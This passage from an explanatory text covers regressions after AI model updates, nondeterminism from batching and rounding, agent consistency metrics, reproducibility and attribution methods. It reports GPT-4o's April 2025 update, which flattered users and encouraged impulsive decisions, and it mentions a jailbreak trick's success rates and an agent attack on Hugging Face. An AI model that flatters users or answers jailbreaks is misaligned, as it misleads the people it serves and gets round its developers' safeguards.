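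*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Two copies of the network ResNet-152, trained from different starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of images with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 caused negative flips on about 3%. An update can also weaken a model's resistance to attack, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats as a separate kind of regression.

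Updating a language model can also make it fail at tasks the old version handled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the update, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. On multiple-choice questions, the answers that went from right to wrong were mostly ones the old model had been unsure about, but on HumanEval the old model's confidence was a poor guide to which solved problems its successor would fail.

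Models used as graders also change when their providers update them. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of several models to rate how relevant a passage was to a search query. With one standard prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human raters from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on another. With a detailed rubric in the prompt, the same update raised agreement on both datasets.

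Yu and colleagues report that regressions under the standard prompt made up 28.0% of the older model's correct ratings. But GPT-5 Mini's agreement fell below 40%, which could not have happened if it had kept the other 72%. The figure fits only as a share of all ratings, which would mean that the newer model got about half of the older one's correct ratings wrong. Other updates caused far fewer regressions, with a figure of 2.3% for the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. A team that updates its grader and its product at the same time may not be able to tell which of them has regressed.

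### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many AI enthusiasts were convinced from their own use that GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 seemed to have become far worse at recognising prime numbers, and some enthusiasts took this as proof they were right.

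Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. They argued that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour, but that the paper they were criticising had not shown a loss of ability.

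Chen and colleagues' revised paper includes 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they left out composites with factors below 30, whereas the revised test includes easy ones such as 16,450. Most of the fall came from how the model responded to the instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. With it, the March version wrote out its working and did much better, while the June version usually just answered "No". The update had removed a useful behavior, but the test can't show whether a different instruction would have restored it.

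The programming test shows how an improvement can break a customer's system. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems ran directly and passed the tests, but in June only 10% did, because the newer version had started to put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. Software that ran the June answers automatically would mostly have failed, even though a programmer reading them would have found them better.

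On questions from an American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong. Chance accounts for some of the changes, since even the same version doesn't always repeat its answers. In an opinion survey, two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June one, compared with 27% between versions. Some changes improved safety. A well-known trick for getting GPT-4 to answer questions it should refuse produced direct answers 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. Zou told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

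Customers can avoid some surprises by choosing a dated version, or snapshot, which the provider promises not to change. But Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. A general model name offers less protection because the provider can switch it to a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

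### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

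The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to their impressions. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. The users' approval was weak evidence of safety, since people who enjoy flattery will probably rate a flattering model highly.

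By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and may block a launch over such problems even when its metrics look good.

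### When the fault was in the ordinary code

A model's answers can change even when nobody has changed the model. In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. A faulty setting on other servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token.

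Users saw what looked much like a worse model, but Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms varied between platforms. The compiler bug could disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

Repairs to the ordinary code also affected other parts of the system. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for an earlier problem with token selection. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler bug it had been hiding. Once they found the bug, they could reproduce it in a short piece of code and replace the faulty calculation with an exact one, whereas OpenAI had no comparable line of code to correct in GPT-4o.

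### Can developers know that they have fixed an AI bug?

How sure developers can be that they have fixed a bug in an AI model depends on the kind of repair and on how they define the bug. Problems such as sycophancy can appear in countless different conversations. Developers can retrain the model and see that it no longer misbehaves on the requests they try, but someone may later find a request that brings the behaviour back. Some people argue that developers can therefore never be sure a bug is fixed, but that is too strong as a general rule.

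If the bug is a wrong score on one letter, they can check the fix by running the retrained model on that letter. If the bug affects hospice letters in general, they can test the model on a fresh sample of them and use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate. These tests give weaker evidence than reading a corrected line of code, but they are still useful.

Developers can also train a model to preserve its predecessor's right answers. Yan and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

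total loss = usual loss + weighted distance between the new model's outputs and the old model's

They gave the distance more weight on examples that the old model had got right, so that the new model would copy the old one's mistakes less closely. When they retrained a small network, negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate barely changed. Giving those examples more weight in the ordinary loss, without the penalty, worked much less well and increased the flips on another dataset. The penalty still left more than a third of the flips, so developers would need to test the new model. Makers of medical software may also have to follow a plan for such changes that they have agreed with their regulator.

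Filters can offer firmer guarantees because they don't change the model. The rule that sends every letter mentioning a hospice to a clerk works whatever the model's weights are, but it will miss a letter that says "palliative ward" instead. A learned filter may catch that letter, but it will make mistakes of its own. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes ReFrain, a system that can only keep or withhold a model's answer, so it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. It may still withhold a right answer, so its developers set its threshold by measuring how many correct answers it withheld on images kept out of training.

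Model editing tries to correct one behaviour by changing selected weights directly. Part of a network can be written as a table of weights, *W*, that turns an internal pattern *k* into an output *Wk*. If developers want the output for *k* to be *v* instead, the smallest change to *W* that achieves this also shifts the output for any other pattern *k*₂ by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *k*₂) / (*k* · *k*)

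where the dot measures how much two patterns overlap. If the pattern for a house-moving letter has a 30% overlap with the one for the hospice letter, it receives 30% of the correction. An edit is local only when the patterns have nothing in common, and developers can't check every pattern that future letters will produce. Activation steering avoids changing the weights, but in the Llama experiment it removed only about half of the misaligned answers.

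Rollback is the surest way to undo a bad update, if the developer has kept the old weights and can restore the code and instructions around them. But it also loses the update's benefits. If the library went back to its old waiver model, it would fix the 400 negative flips in the table but bring back 700 old errors. Yu and colleagues found a similar imbalance with Llama, where moving from version 3 to 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7% and moving back produced one of 21.8%.

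Sheng and Lu tried a compromise in which software sends only the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. With the better warning signal for each of the three cases they highlight, this caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips. But the old model also got some of the requests it received wrong when the new one would have got them right. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three problems. They also chose the signals after seeing the results, which a company deciding in advance could not do.

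None of these ways of restoring an earlier version helps with a fault that was there from the start. The waiver model had never been trained on a letter from a hospice, so the library has no earlier version that would have treated the man properly.

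## Why is it hard to get the same result twice?

A developer who restores an old version of a model gets its old weights back, but may not get its old answers. By contrast, the library's late-fee program always charges a 30-year-old who is four days late 1 dollar. Programmers call this determinism, which means that the same input always gives the same output. Most chatbots, and the agents that companies build on them, are not deterministic. Reproducibility is a broader idea, the ability of the same team or another one to get a result again. It can fail even when every program is deterministic, for instance because nobody kept the data.

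### Randomness by design

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (sum of e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

Here *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99.9% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero the formula no longer works, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

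At any higher temperature, the software picks the next token by a weighted random draw, called sampling. Small differences add up over a long answer. If two runs that have matched so far pick the same next token 98% of the time, they will produce the same 200-token answer only about 2% of the time.

Developers accept this variation because it is useful. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which always choosing the most likely token often led to repetitive text. It also cites work in which a model did much better at mathematics when it sampled several lines of reasoning and chose the most common answer.

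If sampling were the only source of variation, a run could still be repeated, because the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output is determined by a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a model call is repeatable if the seed, the weights, the input, the sampling settings and the numerical conditions are all the same. The numerical conditions are the hardest of these to control.

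### Rounding and server load

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. So (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*), although they are equal in ordinary arithmetic.

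Rounding makes results vary only if the order of the additions varies. Some operations on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. This is a common explanation for the variation, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that it is incomplete, because running a language model typically involves none of these operations. When the same GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, all the results are identical.

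The company traces most of the variation to batching. A server handles many users' requests together to use the chip more efficiently, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can do whole sums by itself, but when it is small, the software may split one long sum between several parts and then combine the subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, so the rounding differs. The usual routines therefore lack batch invariance, the property that the result for one request stays the same however many others the server is processing.

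A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers. But customers can't see or control what other people are asking, so the variation looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless.

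The company then replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

The library's waiver model is much less affected by this problem. Rounding might change the last digits of a letter's score, but that matters only if the score is almost exactly 0.8, the cutoff for a waiver. A chatbot chooses one token at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests one at a time through a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then repeated them on a server handling several at once. Usually the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched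 throughout. But after one token had changed, most of the texts diverged again almost immediately.

Longer answers are more likely to change from one run to the next. Suppose rounding changes the chosen token once in every 5,000 tokens on average. A 500-token answer then has about a 10% chance of changing, while a 15,000-token chain of reasoning has a 95% chance.

### Sixteen bits or thirty-two

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four small models at a temperature of zero on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also varied the format the computer used for numbers. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 keeps more digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps far more digits than either.

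The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Only the two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
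| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

A spread of 9 points is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models, but the test is very small. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Changes in individual answers are more likely to cancel out on a larger test. Answer length also varied, with a standard deviation on AIME'24 of over 9,000 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32 for the two reasoning models.

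Yuan and colleagues show how a model's choice of a single word can change between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. They found that near-ties like this are common in reasoning models.

Using 32 bits makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change which token scores highest, even though the order of the additions can still vary. This also helps when the hardware changes, whereas batch-invariant routines can still give different results on a different type of GPU. However, each weight takes up twice as much memory as it would in 16 bits. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. For researchers who stay with 16 bits, they recommend sampling many answers and reporting the average with error bars.

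Rounding also affects answers at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities that four models gave to tokens while other requests ran alongside. The probabilities varied noticeably when between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when close to 0 or 1. A seed fixes the random draw but not the probabilities. If the software picks "yes" for any draw below the probability of "yes", and the draw is 0.500, a shift in that probability from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the answer.

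### How a small difference becomes a different action

In an agent, a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent that handles refund disputes. Given the same customer message, it might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another, and pass the case to a person in a third. The new information from each action becomes part of the input for the next step. If a task takes 20 decisions and two runs have a 95% chance of making the same choice at each, they have only a 36% chance of following the same path throughout.

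An agent can take different steps each time it does a task and still reach the same outcome, so this variation is not always a problem. But it makes the agent harder to audit, because a reviewer who has approved one way of doing the task may never see the agent do it that way again.

An agent's results also vary for reasons outside the model, which setting a random seed does not control. A web page may change between two runs, a database may have a new entry, or a tool may respond so slowly that the agent tries something else.

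### Measuring an agent's consistency

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks each time. One agent might always succeed on 60% of tasks and always fail on the others. Another might have a 60% chance of success on each task. Both average 60%, but only the first agent's owner can find out which tasks to avoid giving it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates the two. They run an agent several times on each task, take its success rate *p* on that task, and calculate

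outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

The measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. (The first preprint misstated this formula, and the published version corrects it.)

| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency | Chance of eight successes in a row |
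|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and does the same job eight times a day will fail at least once on more than half of days. This inconsistency matters less if somebody can check each result and ask for another attempt, since the chance that three attempts all fail is only 1 in 1,000. However, trying again does not undo a mistake such as paying a refund to the wrong person.

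Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. Tau-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks whose official answers earlier researchers had verified. Each agent attempted every task five times.

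Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both tau-bench and GAIA. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The overall reliability score, which also covers resistance to disturbances and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, rising moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

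Princeton University's results page for GPT-5.5, *Agent*, gives an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. These consistency scores aren't comparable with the figures in the table because they also count how similar the agent's actions and costs were from run to run.

Some of the variation has little to do with the models. GAIA's tasks use the live web, which changes. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, to rule out sampling as a cause, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. For those models, the results don't show how much of the variation came from sampling and how much from rounding. On the other hand, using only five runs makes erratic agents look steadier than they are. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time will often get four or five out of five by luck, and its consistency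 score averages 0.2 when the true value is 0.

Consistency needs a separate measure because high accuracy ensures it only when an agent is nearly perfect. An agent with 99% accuracy scores at least 0.96 for consistency, however its failures are spread. At 80% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so an owner can't infer much about consistency from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to remain in this middle range for some time because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

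### Rebuilding a model from its ingredients

Other researchers may want to reproduce a model's training as well as its answers. The experiments with 50 copies of one image classifier showed that changing only the training seed can produce models with equal scores and different behaviour. But fixing the seed is not enough to rebuild a large model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists other factors that determine the weights, including the training code, data and settings, the versions of all the software, and the exact hardware. The order in which many machines finish their work can even affect which random numbers the training uses.

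Companies rarely publish all of this. Some can't release their training data because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work. The Open Source AI Definition, a standard that the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, allows for this by requiring only enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That may be enough to reproduce an average score, but it is less useful for investigating a particular failure, because the rebuilt system may not fail in the same way.

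Training can be repeated exactly, at least on a modest scale. Hatta cites a team that recorded and replayed the random choices in training, dealt with the variation caused by hardware, and rebuilt seven models exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that two reinforcement-learning runs on a model with 8 billion weights produced identical curves. For the largest models, the main obstacle is money, because few organisations could afford to repeat the training even if they had everything else they needed.

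Tiny numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's attempts and another adjusts the weights. If the two programs round differently, they give the same tokens slightly different probabilities, and the second program in effect learns from the attempts of a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Either making the two programs' numbers identical or applying a standard statistical correction prevented the collapse.

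Results are even harder to repeat for researchers who study a commercial model over the internet. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI offers a seed and a "fingerprint" that helps customers notice changes in its systems, but promises only mostly consistent results. Once a provider withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat a study of it, but anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can keep using that model.

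### Results that repeat but are wrong

A repeatable result can still be misleading if there is data leakage, which occurs when information that a model wouldn't have in real use gets into its training or testing. Suppose 30% of the library's test letters are near-copies of training letters, because some borrowers send the same letter every time. If the model gets 99% of the copies right but only 85% of the rest, its test score is about 89% (0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 85%). Another team using the same code and the same split of the data will get the same score. They would discover the problem only by collecting new letters or looking for duplicates.

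Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), found that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to beat much older statistical methods, but the advantage largely disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. The survey covered scientific papers from before most of today's language models, so it is evidence that leakage happens easily, but it doesn't measure how common leakage is now. Outsiders often can't check a language model for leakage because they don't have its training data.

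### Re-creating a reported failure

Estimates of how often bugs in machine-learning software can be reproduced vary widely. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, mention earlier work suggesting that only 3% are reproducible. They collected 668 bugs from two websites where programmers discuss problems, tried to reproduce 165, and succeeded with 148, or 90%. They did this partly by editing code and supplying missing details, so the 3% figure may reflect poor bug reports more than the bugs themselves.

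*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce 90 bugs from collections that researchers use to test debugging tools. The attempt succeeded for 49, and 46 of those behaved the same way in all 20 runs, so randomness was evidently a minor obstacle for the bugs that appeared at all. Outdated software caused more trouble, and some bugs had to be completely rewritten to run on newer versions. According to a blog post published by Dalhousie University, AI bugs are more likely than conventional ones to come from the hardware or operating system around the program, though the post gives no figures. *RepGen* (2026) presents a method for reproducing bugs by generating and checking code.

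These bugs are mostly in the ordinary code that builds and trains models, where a fault often causes an error message or an obviously broken run. The studies don't show how often an investigator can re-create a harmful answer from a chatbot. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 200 tries, an investigator would have to ask it about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer again. Someone who tried 20 times and saw nothing would have little reason to doubt the complaint.

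Re-creating what an agent did is even harder. The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's list of sources of variation to an imaginary agent that answers the library's letters.

| What varies | How it might change the agent's reply | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The agent asks for proof instead of refusing | The seed and the sampling settings |
| Computation | A busier server changes the rounding | Control over batch size, hardware and software versions |
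| The model's input | A search of old decisions finds different letters | A copy of the complete input at each step |
| Surrounding code | A slow response triggers a second attempt | The version of the code and a record of timings |
| Tools and outside world | The borrower has since paid the fee | Recorded tool results, or a copy of the database |

A company that saves all this can replay the incident, but it has to start saving before anything goes wrong. The complete record may also contain private information, and privacy rules were one reason Anthropic's engineers struggled to find the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025.

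An exact replay of a large incident may be impossible. The attack on Hugging Face depended on when hundreds of agents read each other's messages and on how another company's computers responded. METR's investigators worked from saved transcripts. OpenAI's later test of its production safeguards measured how often similar behaviour occurred under controlled conditions, without re-creating the attack. Such measurements can show whether a safeguard helps, even if nobody can repeat the original event.

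### What repeatable answers cost

Some engineers reply that the unpredictability of machine learning is mostly a choice. Hatta cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which considers the problem overstated and thinks careful control of seeds and parallel computation can solve most of it. The evidence on rounding largely supports this. LMSYS added a setting for deterministic answers to SGLang, its widely used software for running language models, and reported an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. LMSYS still recommends the setting mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

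Making one user's answer repeatable can also slow the server for others. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second while handling 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. In their alternative, the server generates text at full speed, then recalculates the tokens of requests that need deterministic answers in fixed-size groups. If the results differ, it goes back to the last matching token. More than half of the requests that needed deterministic answers never had to go back. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a repeatable size, so the server can keep most of its fast routines.

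The existing settings don't always give exactly the same result. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, by comparing every score a model produced, bit by bit. On a Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every test. On a Gemma model, all four failed some tests, and when only the batch changed, between 65% and 86% of the comparisons matched. Different scores can still produce the same text, so users might see far fewer differences. The team's own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and comes with a partly automated mathematical proof, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

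A company that runs a model on its own servers can therefore make the model's answers repeatable, or nearly repeatable, if it accepts the drawbacks. Conventional programs also have faults that appear only occasionally. So varying answers, unlike the lack of a specification, are not an inevitable result of learning from data. But a customer can't choose repeatability on a provider's behalf, and no setting will stop the outside world from changing while an agent works.

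### The same wrong answer every time

Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism is the wrong goal because a language model produces a range of answers with different probabilities, and looking at only one hides how the model behaves. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous answer to some question. A test at a temperature of zero will probably never show that answer, but users of a product that samples its answers will see it once in every 50 attempts on average.

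This is a good argument against testing a product at a temperature its users won't get, but a weaker one against determinism. SGLang's deterministic mode can sample at any temperature and gives the same answer only when the seed is also the same. A tester can use 1,000 seeds to see the range of answers, then reuse one of them to study a particular failure. The paper's claim that deterministic inference "kills" a model's abilities applies to always picking the most likely token, not to making the random choices repeatable.

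Joshi and colleagues more usefully distinguish several kinds of stability. An engineer looking for a bug may need every bit to be identical. Someone estimating risk only needs each kind of answer to keep occurring at the same rate. Most users care only that the meaning stays the same, and making a model deterministic does not guarantee this.

Suppose a chatbot at a temperature of zero is deciding whether a letter deserves a waiver. It gives "yes" a probability of 51%, so it answers yes every time, and a tester who submits the same letter 100 times will find it perfectly consistent. If the borrower had written "I was in hospital" instead of "I was hospitalised", the probability might have been 49%, and the chatbot would have answered no every time. Rabanser and colleagues found this sensitivity in many of the agents they tested. Most handled failed tools and rearranged data well, but some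 became much less accurate when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, especially on GAIA.

Repeatability does help an investigator study such a case. If the chatbot refuses the second letter every time, she can change one word at a time to find out which one causes the refusal, though she still won't know why that word has that effect.

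## Why is it hard to say why a model gave an output?

A programmer can usually find out why conventional software gave an output by using a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at any line and shows the values it is using. When she reruns the case behind the complaint about the library's late fee, the debugger shows an age of 65 at the line that checks for "greater than 65", so the check fails and the program charges the fee. Each step follows from the one before, and someone wrote each line for a reason she can look up.

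A programmer can pause a model, as she can a conventional program, and if she has the model's weights, she can see every number in the calculation. But one step might multiply 0.031 by a weight of −1.74 and add the result to thousands of similar products. That weight came from training, not from a requirement, and the number has no meaning by itself.

### Concepts spread over many units

The simple waiver model had one weight for each word, so anyone could see what "hospice" contributed. Large networks instead use distributed representations, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, or neurons, and each unit is part of many patterns. The table shows how a network could store three concepts in two units.

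| The letter mentions | Activity of unit A | Activity of unit B |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | 1 | 0 |
| A theft | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A house move | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If unit A reads −0.5, the letter may be about a theft or a house move, and you need unit B to tell which. When a letter mentions several things, their patterns add up, so a letter that mentions all three gives 0 on both units, the same as a letter that mentions none. This rarely causes confusion if few letters mention more than one, so a network can hold more concepts than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, cite it as one likely reason why single neurons often serve several seemingly unrelated functions.

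Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), compares a language model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, argues that today's neural networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do, so engineers can neither explain them nor verify them part by part. Research on the insides of models suggests he is partly wrong, because some of this structure exists. Finding it takes a lot of work, and nobody has found all of it.

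### Crediting parts of the input

Attribution methods give each part of the input a share of the credit for the output, mostly without examining what happens inside the model. SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For example, if a letter mentions a hospital and encloses a doctor's note, an investigator could run the waiver model on versions with one or both of these removed.

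| The letter contains | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Only the hospital | 0.6 |
| Only the doctor's note | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The rule takes the increase from adding each item, and averages it over the possible orders of adding them:

credit for the hospital = ½ × [(0.6 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.5

credit for the note = ½ × [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.6)] = 0.2

The credits add up to 0.7, the gap between the score with both items and the score with neither. Twenty items would require running over a million versions, so the software usually estimates the credits from a sample of them.

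Another reasonable method deletes one item at a time from the full letter and records how far the score falls. Here it gives the hospital 0.6 and the note 0.3, which are close to SHAP's values. But suppose a letter mentions both a hospital and an operation, and either one alone raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9. Deleting either one leaves the score at 0.9, so this method gives both items zero credit, while SHAP's rule gives each 0.35. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and an investigator who runs only one may not realise this.

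In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that explain an image classifier's output by drawing a heat map over the image to show which parts mattered. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods' maps changed, as they should, but others stayed nearly the same, so those maps could not have been showing what the classifier had learned. Such maps can still look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, which people expect to matter.

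Later researchers have mostly tested attribution by deletion. They remove the parts of the input that were given the most credit for the model's answer and measure how quickly that answer becomes less likely. A faster drop suggests that the credit was assigned correctly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies this test to language models, whose answers depend partly on text they have already written. Its method traces influence through that text back to the user's input. On two sets of questions, it did better than the usual approach in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

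Even so, the choice of test can change which method looks best. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods on models that answer questions about images, using both deletion tests and insertion tests, which add the most credited parts back first. One method, VTRACE, scored best in nine of the 12 comparisons. On a set of visual puzzles, however, VTRACE won both deletion tests but a different method won both insertion tests. In every test of this kind, an input with pieces missing may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may be poor evidence of how it handles complete inputs.

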